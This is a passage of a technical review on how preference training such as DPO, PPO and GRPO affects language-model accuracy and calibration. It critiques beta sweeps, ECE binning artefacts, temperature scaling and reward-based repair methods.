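Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 58.7% between two checkpoints about 60 updates apart, while the margin grew by 4 nats per token. Yuan calls this fall a "damage window", but up to the second checkpoint accuracy fell by roughly 5 to 6 percentage points for each additional nat, so the average decline was close to linear in the margin. Accuracy then stopped falling, even though the margin more than doubled.

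Invalid labels are a better candidate for a sudden change. They were almost absent after 30 updates but made up a fifth of the answers by the fourth checkpoint in the table, where the model was inventing labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". There was no checkpoint in between, so the increase could have taken five updates or fifty. Valid but wrong labels rose slowly throughout the run.

A single seed can also misleadingly suggest a collapse. On another task, which required a structured tool call, one seed's accuracy fell from 94% to 77% and recovered to 96% by the next checkpoint. Five of the eight seeds stayed above 93% at the checkpoint where this one dropped.

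### A sweep over 13 betas

The main evidence for a jump between runs comes from *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026). Pollanen trained three pretrained models, Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, at 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 updates of four preference pairs each.

Pollanen then tested the models on 14 short probes, three of them about logic. The margin on a probe is the average log-probability per token of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so it is positive when the model favours the right answer. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. The last column is the reported preference margin divided by beta, for reasons explained below.

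| Beta | Average logic margin | Reported preference margin | Preference margin ÷ beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.001 | −0.65 | 3.1 | 3,100 |
| 0.002 | −0.64 | 3.8 | 1,900 |
| 0.004 | −0.33 | 5.8 | 1,450 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 | 1,120 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 | 560 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 | 300 |
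| 0.020 | −0.02 | 5.0 | 250 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 | 6.9 | 140 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

The logic margin was positive only at betas of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. Pollanen calls this a phase transition, meaning a sharp change over a narrow range rather than a physical mechanism. Among the other models, Qwen1.5-7B changed smoothly across the sweep, while LLaMA-2-7B's logic margin stayed negative.

The sign changes in Mistral-7B are weak evidence of a jump. Across five seeds at a beta of 0.006, the logic margin had a standard deviation of about 0.13 (variance 0.016). Between betas of 0.008 and 0.020, the margins in the table range only from −0.06 to +0.16, so a different seed could easily have changed their signs. A separate test at a beta of 0.01, also with 200 updates, averaged +0.29 over five seeds, compared with +0.04 in the sweep. Pollanen acknowledges that the edges of the positive region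 depend on the seed.

A small shift in the margin can also look important when it changes the margin's sign. If the margin on a one-token answer rose from −0.23 to +0.16, the right answer's share of the pair's probability would rise from 44% to 54%. The model would switch from the wrong answer to the right one, although its probabilities would have changed only moderately.

The broader pattern is more convincing, with logic margins near zero at intermediate betas and around −0.4 or lower at the extremes. But margins that rose and fell smoothly with beta would also produce this pattern, and drift in Kruzhilov's SGD sweep had a similar shape.

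Two other measurements seem to change more abruptly. Between betas of 0.008 and 0.009, the reported preference margin fell from 7.3 to 5.0, and its average change from one update to the next fell by 37%. These drops may be largely the same effect, because a margin that grows less will usually change less at each update. In another test with a shorter training schedule, the margin on a different set of logic probes rose by 175% between betas of 0.009 and 0.010. These results all come from single seeds, so the runs should be repeated.

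These results don't measure calibration. The logic result averages three probes, and at a beta of 0.01 the model answered only one of them correctly. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K was highest at a beta of 0.02. Pollanen describes the logic margins at that beta as strongly negative, but the table gives −0.02.

### What a larger beta meant in the sweep

Pollanen treats a larger beta as stronger pressure from the preference data, whereas the usual reading is that it keeps the model closer to the reference. The two views could be compatible under SGD, because a larger beta makes the early updates larger and a run of 200 updates is short.

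But Pollanen used AdamW, which largely cancels that effect. The higher of Kruzhilov's two estimates implies that updates at the start of training would be only about 2% smaller than normal, even at 0.0005, the smallest beta in the sweep. The estimates come from other models, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor for step size to explain Pollanen's reading.

The reported preference margins suggest another explanation. DPO margins often include the factor of beta, but Pollanen does not state whether these do. If they do, dividing by beta gives the margins in the last column of the table, which fall from about 3,000 nats at the smallest betas to 83 at the largest. The model would then have moved further at small betas, which fits the usual reading. One of Pollanen's hypotheses also assumes that the pull toward the reference dominates above a beta of about 0.01.

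### Training at one beta before another

Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 updates at a beta of 0.01. The other trained for 200 updates at 0.02 and then another 200 at 0.01. If a model's final state depended only on its last beta, the groups should have had similar results.

| Probes | Beta 0.01 only | Beta 0.02, then 0.01 | p-value |
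|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Sycophancy | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

All the averages fell after training at both betas, and the direction was the same in all five seeds. For logic, a rank-based test gave p = 0.0625, the smallest two-sided value possible with five pairs, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 level with only five seeds.

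The main problem is that the second group trained for twice as long, so its lower scores could come from the extra updates rather than from starting at a higher beta. A third group that trained for 400 updates at a beta of 0.01 would separate these explanations. Pollanen also does not say whether the second stage kept the original reference model. If it used the model from the first stage instead, the total drift could have been larger.

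How to interpret the result also depends on what beta does. Pollanen describes the first stage as exposure to high pressure that causes lasting damage. But a higher beta is usually understood to restrain the model more, so the first stage, with a beta of 0.02 rather than 0.01, would have been the gentler one.

*Capability Traps in DPO*, an ICML 2026 poster, is probably a later version of the same study, so the two should not count as independent confirmation. Its lay summary describes three open models, many training settings and a test in which aggressive training came first. It also reports that logic declined in one model as the preference score rose, as Pollanen found in LLaMA-2-7B. But it describes lasting damage to mathematics and formatting, whereas Pollanen's table shows damage to logic and formatting. The path effect on logic may therefore not have held up under further analysis.

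### How scoring can create a jump

A metric can change abruptly when the model's behaviour has changed only slightly. In one of Yuan's tasks, the model had to extract a section number from a filing. At the checkpoint after 84 to 98 updates, accuracy was 61.6% under exact matching but 98.8% when "1" and "Item 1" counted as the same answer, because the model could still find the section numbers but had changed how it wrote them.

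ECE has a similar weakness at bin edges, as an earlier example showed. Suppose a test has two equally large groups of questions, and the model is right on 60% of the first group and 90% of the second. Its confidence starts at 75% on both, then rises steadily across checkpoints on the first group only. The table uses ten equal-width bins, with an edge at 80%.

| Checkpoint | Confidence, first group | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
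|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.00 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 77% | 76% | 75% | 0.01 | 0.191 |
| 3 | 79% | 77% | 75% | 0.02 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 81% | 78% | 75% | 0.18 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 83% | 79% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.203 |

ECE rises ninefold between the third and fourth checkpoints, although average confidence increases by only one percentage point. The two groups' errors mostly cancel until the first group's confidence rises above 80% and the group moves into a separate bin.

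The Brier score does not use bins. For the model's chosen answers, it is

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

where p_i is the confidence on question i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. It is a proper score, which means that a model gets the best expected result by giving its true probability of being right. If that probability is a, the expected score is (p − a)² + a(1 − a), which is lowest when p equals a. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it complements ECE and does not replace it.

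Jumps this large happen only when many questions have nearly the same confidence. When confidence is more spread out, only a few questions cross a bin edge at a time. The comparison by Chidambaram and colleagues also suggests that the problem is uncommon, at least for image classifiers. A researcher can check whether the bin edges caused a jump by moving them slightly and seeing whether the jump moves too.

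### A test for a sudden change

A training run can be divided into phases even if the changes between them were gradual. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps on ordinary text, without preference training, and divided each run into three phases. Average ECE rose from 0.0049 in the first phase to 0.0058 in the second. But the method always returns three phases, even for a smooth curve. It ended the first phase where confidence peaked within the first half of training. Because confidence rose steadily, that peak would come near the end of that half, and the method placed the boundary at step 1,500.

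A better test would compare a smooth curve with one that also allows a jump. For a calibration measure M after t updates, the two models could be

$$M_{\text{smooth}}(t)=a+b\left(1-e^{-t/s}\right)$$

$$M_{\text{jump}}(t)=a+b\left(1-e^{-t/s}\right)+c\,\mathbf 1[t\ge t_0]$$

Here a is the starting value, b is the size of the gradual change and s sets its speed. The jump has size c and occurs at update t₀. The symbol **1**[t ≥ t₀] is 0 before that update and 1 from then on. The smooth model can fit a fast start followed by a plateau. Researchers should also fit an S-shaped curve, because a delayed but gradual change could otherwise be mistaken for a jump.

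The jump model will always fit at least as well as the smooth curve, since it has two more parameters and can place the jump wherever it helps most. To test whether the improvement is more than chance, researchers could simulate many runs from the best smooth curve and fit both models to each one. The noise should be correlated between neighbouring checkpoints, as in real training. If the jump improves the fit to the real data more than it does in 95% of the simulations, that would be evidence of a sudden change.

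The data would need to meet several conditions:

- **Dense early checkpoints.** Saving every update for the first 20 or so, then at gradually longer intervals, would capture a fast start. No statistical method can locate a jump more precisely than the gap between checkpoints.
- **Separate fits for each seed.** If five runs each had a jump of 0.10 in ECE at updates 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120, their average would rise in steps of 0.02 and look gradual.
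- **Enough test questions.** At an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 500 questions and 0.5 points with 10,000. Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the noise in the changes.
- **Several measures.** ECE, average confidence and accuracy show what kind of error has changed. Calculating the Brier score over all the answer options keeps it continuous even when the model's top answer changes.

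Researchers should also plot calibration against drift on the test questions. If ECE jumps during training but changes smoothly with drift, the model was drifting faster at that point, which a higher learning rate could cause even if calibration has no threshold. If ECE jumps at a similar amount of drift in runs with different learning rates, a threshold is more plausible, and a KL budget just below it could prevent much of the calibration loss.

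The equivalent test for a jump between settings is a finer sweep of beta, with several seeds at each value. Pollanen's logic margin rose by 0.39 between betas of 0.006 and 0.008. If the change is smooth, adding runs at 0.0065, 0.007 and 0.0075 should divide that rise into smaller steps. If most of the rise still falls between two neighbouring betas, however close they are, the change is abrupt.

Researchers could begin some of this work without new training, because Yuan has released the weights from all 40 checkpoints, five for each seed. Measuring the checkpoints' ECE on multiple-choice questions would show roughly when calibration changed and how much seeds differ, but five checkpoints per run are too few to distinguish an abrupt change from a fast but gradual one.

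## How much of the loss is a change of scale, and whether it can be avoided

In four models, Xiao and colleagues removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error by dividing the logits by one fitted number. A later study of other models removed up to 94%. Developers can therefore remove much of the error without retraining. Changing the reward or the loss can also lower ECE during training, but the researchers who tried this did not report how far their models drifted from the reference, so it is still unknown whether those models would be better calibrated than ordinary ones at the same distance.

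### What one temperature can test

If preference training only lowered the temperature of a well-calibrated model, temperature scaling would bring its ECE back to zero, as derived earlier. If training sharpened some predictions more than others, temperature scaling would leave some error.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on every two-option question and is right 70% of the time. Training raises its confidence to 84% on half of the questions and changes nothing on the others, so exact ECE rises to 7.2 percentage points. A temperature of 2 restores 70% confidence on the sharpened half but lowers confidence on the other half to 60%. This reduces ECE to 4.8 points, the lowest value any single temperature can give.

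If the model was well calibrated before preference training, a large calibration error after temperature scaling is evidence against uniform sharpening. A small remaining error doesn't prove that only the scale changed, because the model may also have changed its answers.

### Four models and two sets of questions

Xiao and colleagues tested finished 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on a mix of questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and OpenBookQA (elementary science), using 3,000 for fitting and 2,000 others for testing. They also tested on 2,000 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for fitting. They chose each model's temperature to minimise ECE on validation questions.

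| Model | ECE on the mix, before and after | Share removed | ECE on ARC-Challenge, before and after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 0.195, 0.113 | 42% | 0.121, 0.068 | 44% |
| Vicuna | 0.142, 0.060 | 58% | 0.085, 0.022 | 74% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.156, 0.067 | 57% | 0.133, 0.116 | 12% |
| Mistral | 0.201, 0.080 | 60% | 0.132, 0.099 | 25% |

The error that remains on the mix is too large to be chance. With 2,000 questions spread evenly over eight bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02. Part of the error may come from combining three datasets that each need a different temperature. The paper's plots for the Llama model also show that calibration differs between answer letters, which one temperature cannot correct. Some of the error may predate preference training.

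The results on ARC-Challenge vary more. The fitted temperature worked at least as well there for Llama and Vicuna, but much less well for OLMo 2 and Mistral. The weak OLMo 2 result did not recur in a repeat test with 14 bins instead of ten, where its ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.027, a reduction of 70%. More bins usually raise ECE slightly, so something else may have changed between the tests, such as the fitted temperature. Mistral's reduction was still small with 14 bins, at 19%.

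Vicuna may not belong in this comparison. The paper labels it an RLHF model, but its appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 user-shared conversations.

### Temperatures that work better or worse

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had more success with a single temperature in *SupportCal*. They fitted it without labelled answers, by bringing the post-trained model's probabilities close to those of its pretrained version. They gave less weight to questions on which the two models chose different answers. On MedMCQA, ECE fell from 50.4 to 2.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and from 27.3 to 5.0 for Qwen2.5 14B. After scaling, the average across twelve models was 5.1 points.

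Fitting and testing on one dataset may explain part of the advantage over Xiao and colleagues' results. The models also differ, and the comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference training.

A single temperature removed most of these models' ECE, but training changed more than their temperature. A pure change of scale would leave every answer the same. In a broader set of models, Luo and colleagues found that the pretrained and post-trained versions disagreed on a median of 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of MathQA questions.

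In an earlier test, Kadavath and colleagues also found that using a temperature of 2.5 for every evaluation largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

The data used to fit the temperature also matters. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fitted one temperature on general instructions and responses, then tested it on MMLU. The paper compared this single temperature with a small added network that chooses a temperature for each token, and therefore for each multiple-choice answer.

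| Model | ECE before | One temperature | Temperature for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |

This suggests that different questions need different corrections. But most tokens in the fitting data were ordinary prose, so the single temperature may have been wrong for answer letters. The added network also used a loss that pushes wrong predictions toward equal probabilities. With other losses, its ECE on the smaller Llama model was as high as 0.226, so varying the temperature accounts for only part of the improvement.

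*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* argues that a fixed model may have no single temperature that suits every dataset. It proposes training the model to have higher entropy on held-out questions while still fitting the training answers.

### Repairing calibration with more training

Xiao and colleagues also repaired the models by fine-tuning them on the 3,000 labelled questions. They trained one version only on the correct answer letter. They trained another on the question text as well and added a penalty for calibration error. The table gives results on the mixed test set.

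| Model | Accuracy and ECE before | After training on the letter | After training on question and letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 62.3%, 0.195 | 64.1%, 0.024 | 83.4%, 0.090 |
| Vicuna | 43.4%, 0.142 | 44.8%, 0.038 | 60.2%, 0.047 |
| OLMo 2 | 62.1%, 0.156 | 66.1%, 0.054 | 85.1%, 0.099 |
| Mistral | 63.3%, 0.201 | 65.1%, 0.065 | 83.0%, 0.098 |

Training on the letter reduced ECE more than temperature scaling did for all four models and slightly raised accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, it clearly beat temperature scaling for OLMo 2 and Mistral, did about as well for Llama, and did worse for Vicuna.

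The repair seems to have preserved most of what the models learned from preferences. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 21.4% to 22.6% for Llama and fell from 24.2% to 22.9% for OLMo 2. The models became better calibrated while moving away from their preference-trained versions. The paper does not report how far the repaired models are from the original reference models.

The study also does not establish how much of the original error came from DPO. A plot shows the Llama model's ECE after pretraining, SFT, DPO and repair, but the text gives values only for the last two stages, 0.195 after DPO and 0.024 after the repair. All four models were finished releases, so the study did not vary beta or training length.

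### Whether higher accuracy prevents calibration

Training on the question as well as the letter gave much higher accuracy but also higher ECE. Xiao and colleagues explain this by dividing models into two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below this threshold are in the "calibratable" regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Models above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime and would have to lose accuracy to become perfectly calibrated.

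This is true by definition for the models used to set the threshold, but it is not a general mathematical limit. If a model answers 85% of a set of questions correctly, setting its confidence to 85% on every question would bring its ECE to zero without changing any answer. A model that put 100% probability on the right answer to every question would also be perfectly calibrated. The paper's bounds assume that a model can represent any distribution over responses, which would allow both solutions.

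The upper bound is also not guaranteed for every model. In the calibratable regime, the researchers bound ECE by twice the gap between the model's accuracy and the threshold. For a threshold of 60% and an accuracy of 58%, the limit would be 4 percentage points. But their proof shows only that some model with that accuracy meets the limit, so another with the same accuracy could have a much larger error. They also leave open how to find the threshold for a real model, so the regimes describe their results better than they predict new ones.

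The calibration penalty itself had mixed effects. It sorts training predictions into confidence bins and pulls the top answer's probability toward the accuracy in its bin. With the penalty, Llama's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 83.4%, while its ECE barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.090. OLMo 2 and Mistral also lost accuracy with almost no change in ECE. Only Vicuna's ECE fell substantially, from 0.122 to 0.047, but its accuracy dropped from 83.2% to 60.2%.

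### Why calibration could differ at equal drift

Two rewards can move a model equally far from its reference model and have opposite effects on calibration. Suppose the reference model gives its top answer 60% probability on every two-option question and is right 60% of the time. One reward raises that probability to 90%. Accuracy stays at 60%, so the model becomes overconfident by 30 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.23 nats from the reference.

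Another reward, which favours the right answer, can raise that answer's probability from 60% to 90% where the model was already right and from 40% to 73% where it was wrong, with the same drift on every question. The model then answers every question correctly with an average confidence of 83%, so it is underconfident by 17 points. A KL budget alone does not determine which of these outcomes occurs.

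### Changing the reward

Leng and colleagues changed the reward to counter the bias toward high stated confidence that they had found. Their first method, PPO-M, fine-tunes the reward model before PPO. It attaches random confidence scores to pairs of responses and trains the reward model to favour high scores on preferred responses and low scores on rejected ones.

Their second method, PPO-C, keeps the original reward model but adjusts its output:

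$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1.0 and the model states 90% confidence, a response with a reward of 1.5 gains 0.4, and one with a reward of 0.5 loses 0.4. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response scores above the average.

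The table averages the paper's results over six datasets and two ways of prompting. The third row is a control that used the same prompts as PPO-M, some of which asked for a confidence score, but kept the original reward model.

| Method | Llama3-8B accuracy | Llama3-8B ECE | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.9% | 0.387 | 58.5% | 0.369 |
| Ordinary PPO | 59.2% | 0.355 | 59.5% | 0.369 |
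| PPO with confidence prompts | 58.8% | 0.403 | 59.6% | 0.373 |
| PPO-M | 60.2% | 0.315 | 59.6% | 0.299 |
| PPO-C | 59.7% | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.324 |

Both methods lowered ECE with little change in accuracy, so the improvement came mostly from the confidence scores. Llama's scores did not get better at separating right answers from wrong ones, since average AUROC was about 0.56 with ordinary PPO and both new methods. The model mainly became less confident overall, which is similar to a change of scale. Mistral's AUROC rose by one to two points.

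The researchers also added PPO-M's confidence comparisons to the DPO loss, calling the method CDPO. They took models already trained with DPO and trained them with CDPO for another epoch at a beta of 0.01. Mistral's average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224, and Llama's from 0.423 to 0.293. Another epoch of ordinary DPO on the same data lowered Mistral's to 0.283 but barely changed Llama's. CDPO also lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K with reasoning from 57.7% to 52.8%.

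These results all concern confidence stated in words, which can behave differently from answer probabilities. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models preferred confident wording to hedging even at the maximum temperature. Correcting the logits may therefore leave overconfident language in place, and answer probabilities may stay sharp even if the confidence score improves.

All the PPO runs for a given model started with the same KL coefficient (0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral), but they may still have drifted by different amounts.

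### Training the answer token directly

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with rewards based on correct answers rather than human preferences. The models reasoned before giving a final answer, and the researchers used the probability of that answer's token as the measure of confidence.

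The models were almost certain of their answers before training began. Across 64 sampled responses to each training question, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the final answers had a probability above 99%. Replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning for a different answer changed its decision at least 92% of the time, and confidence remained close to 100%. The final token seems to reflect what the reasoning concluded, not how likely that conclusion is to be right.

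The researchers therefore removed the GRPO update from the answer token and gave that token its own loss. This loss pushes the probability of a right answer toward 100%, but if the answer is wrong, it pushes all the options toward equal probability. The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Accuracy, GRPO | ECE, GRPO | Accuracy, added loss | ECE, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
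| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7% | 24.4% | 73.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8% | 17.0% | 79.2% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8% | 14.8% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

The paper reports that ECE fell by up to 9 points. It also fell on the three other datasets, two of which the researchers had not used for training. However, they chose each checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

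The added loss favours some overconfidence over perfect calibration. Suppose a model is right on 70% of a group of five-option questions that it cannot tell apart. The loss is lowest when its confidence is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is 6 points too high. With two options, the loss is lowest at 0.85, which is 15 points too high. On a two-option content moderation task, where accuracy was 88% to 90%, the loss would favour overconfidence of 5 to 6 points. Measured ECE was 7 to 9 points.

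Correcting the probabilities after ordinary GRPO sometimes worked better than using the added loss. On the moderation task, isotonic regression, which fits a nondecreasing curve from confidence to accuracy, lowered ECE to between 4 and 5 points for all three models. ECE was higher with the added loss alone. Combining the two methods lowered it to between 3 and 4 points.

A KL penalty helped much less in this experiment. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.05 lowered the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA only from 24.4 to 23.1 points. The penalty was far more effective in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the reference model was better calibrated.

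Neither Leng and colleagues nor Yaldiz and colleagues report how far their models drifted, so their methods may have improved calibration at a given drift or may have changed the drift as well. No one has yet made the comparison at equal drift.
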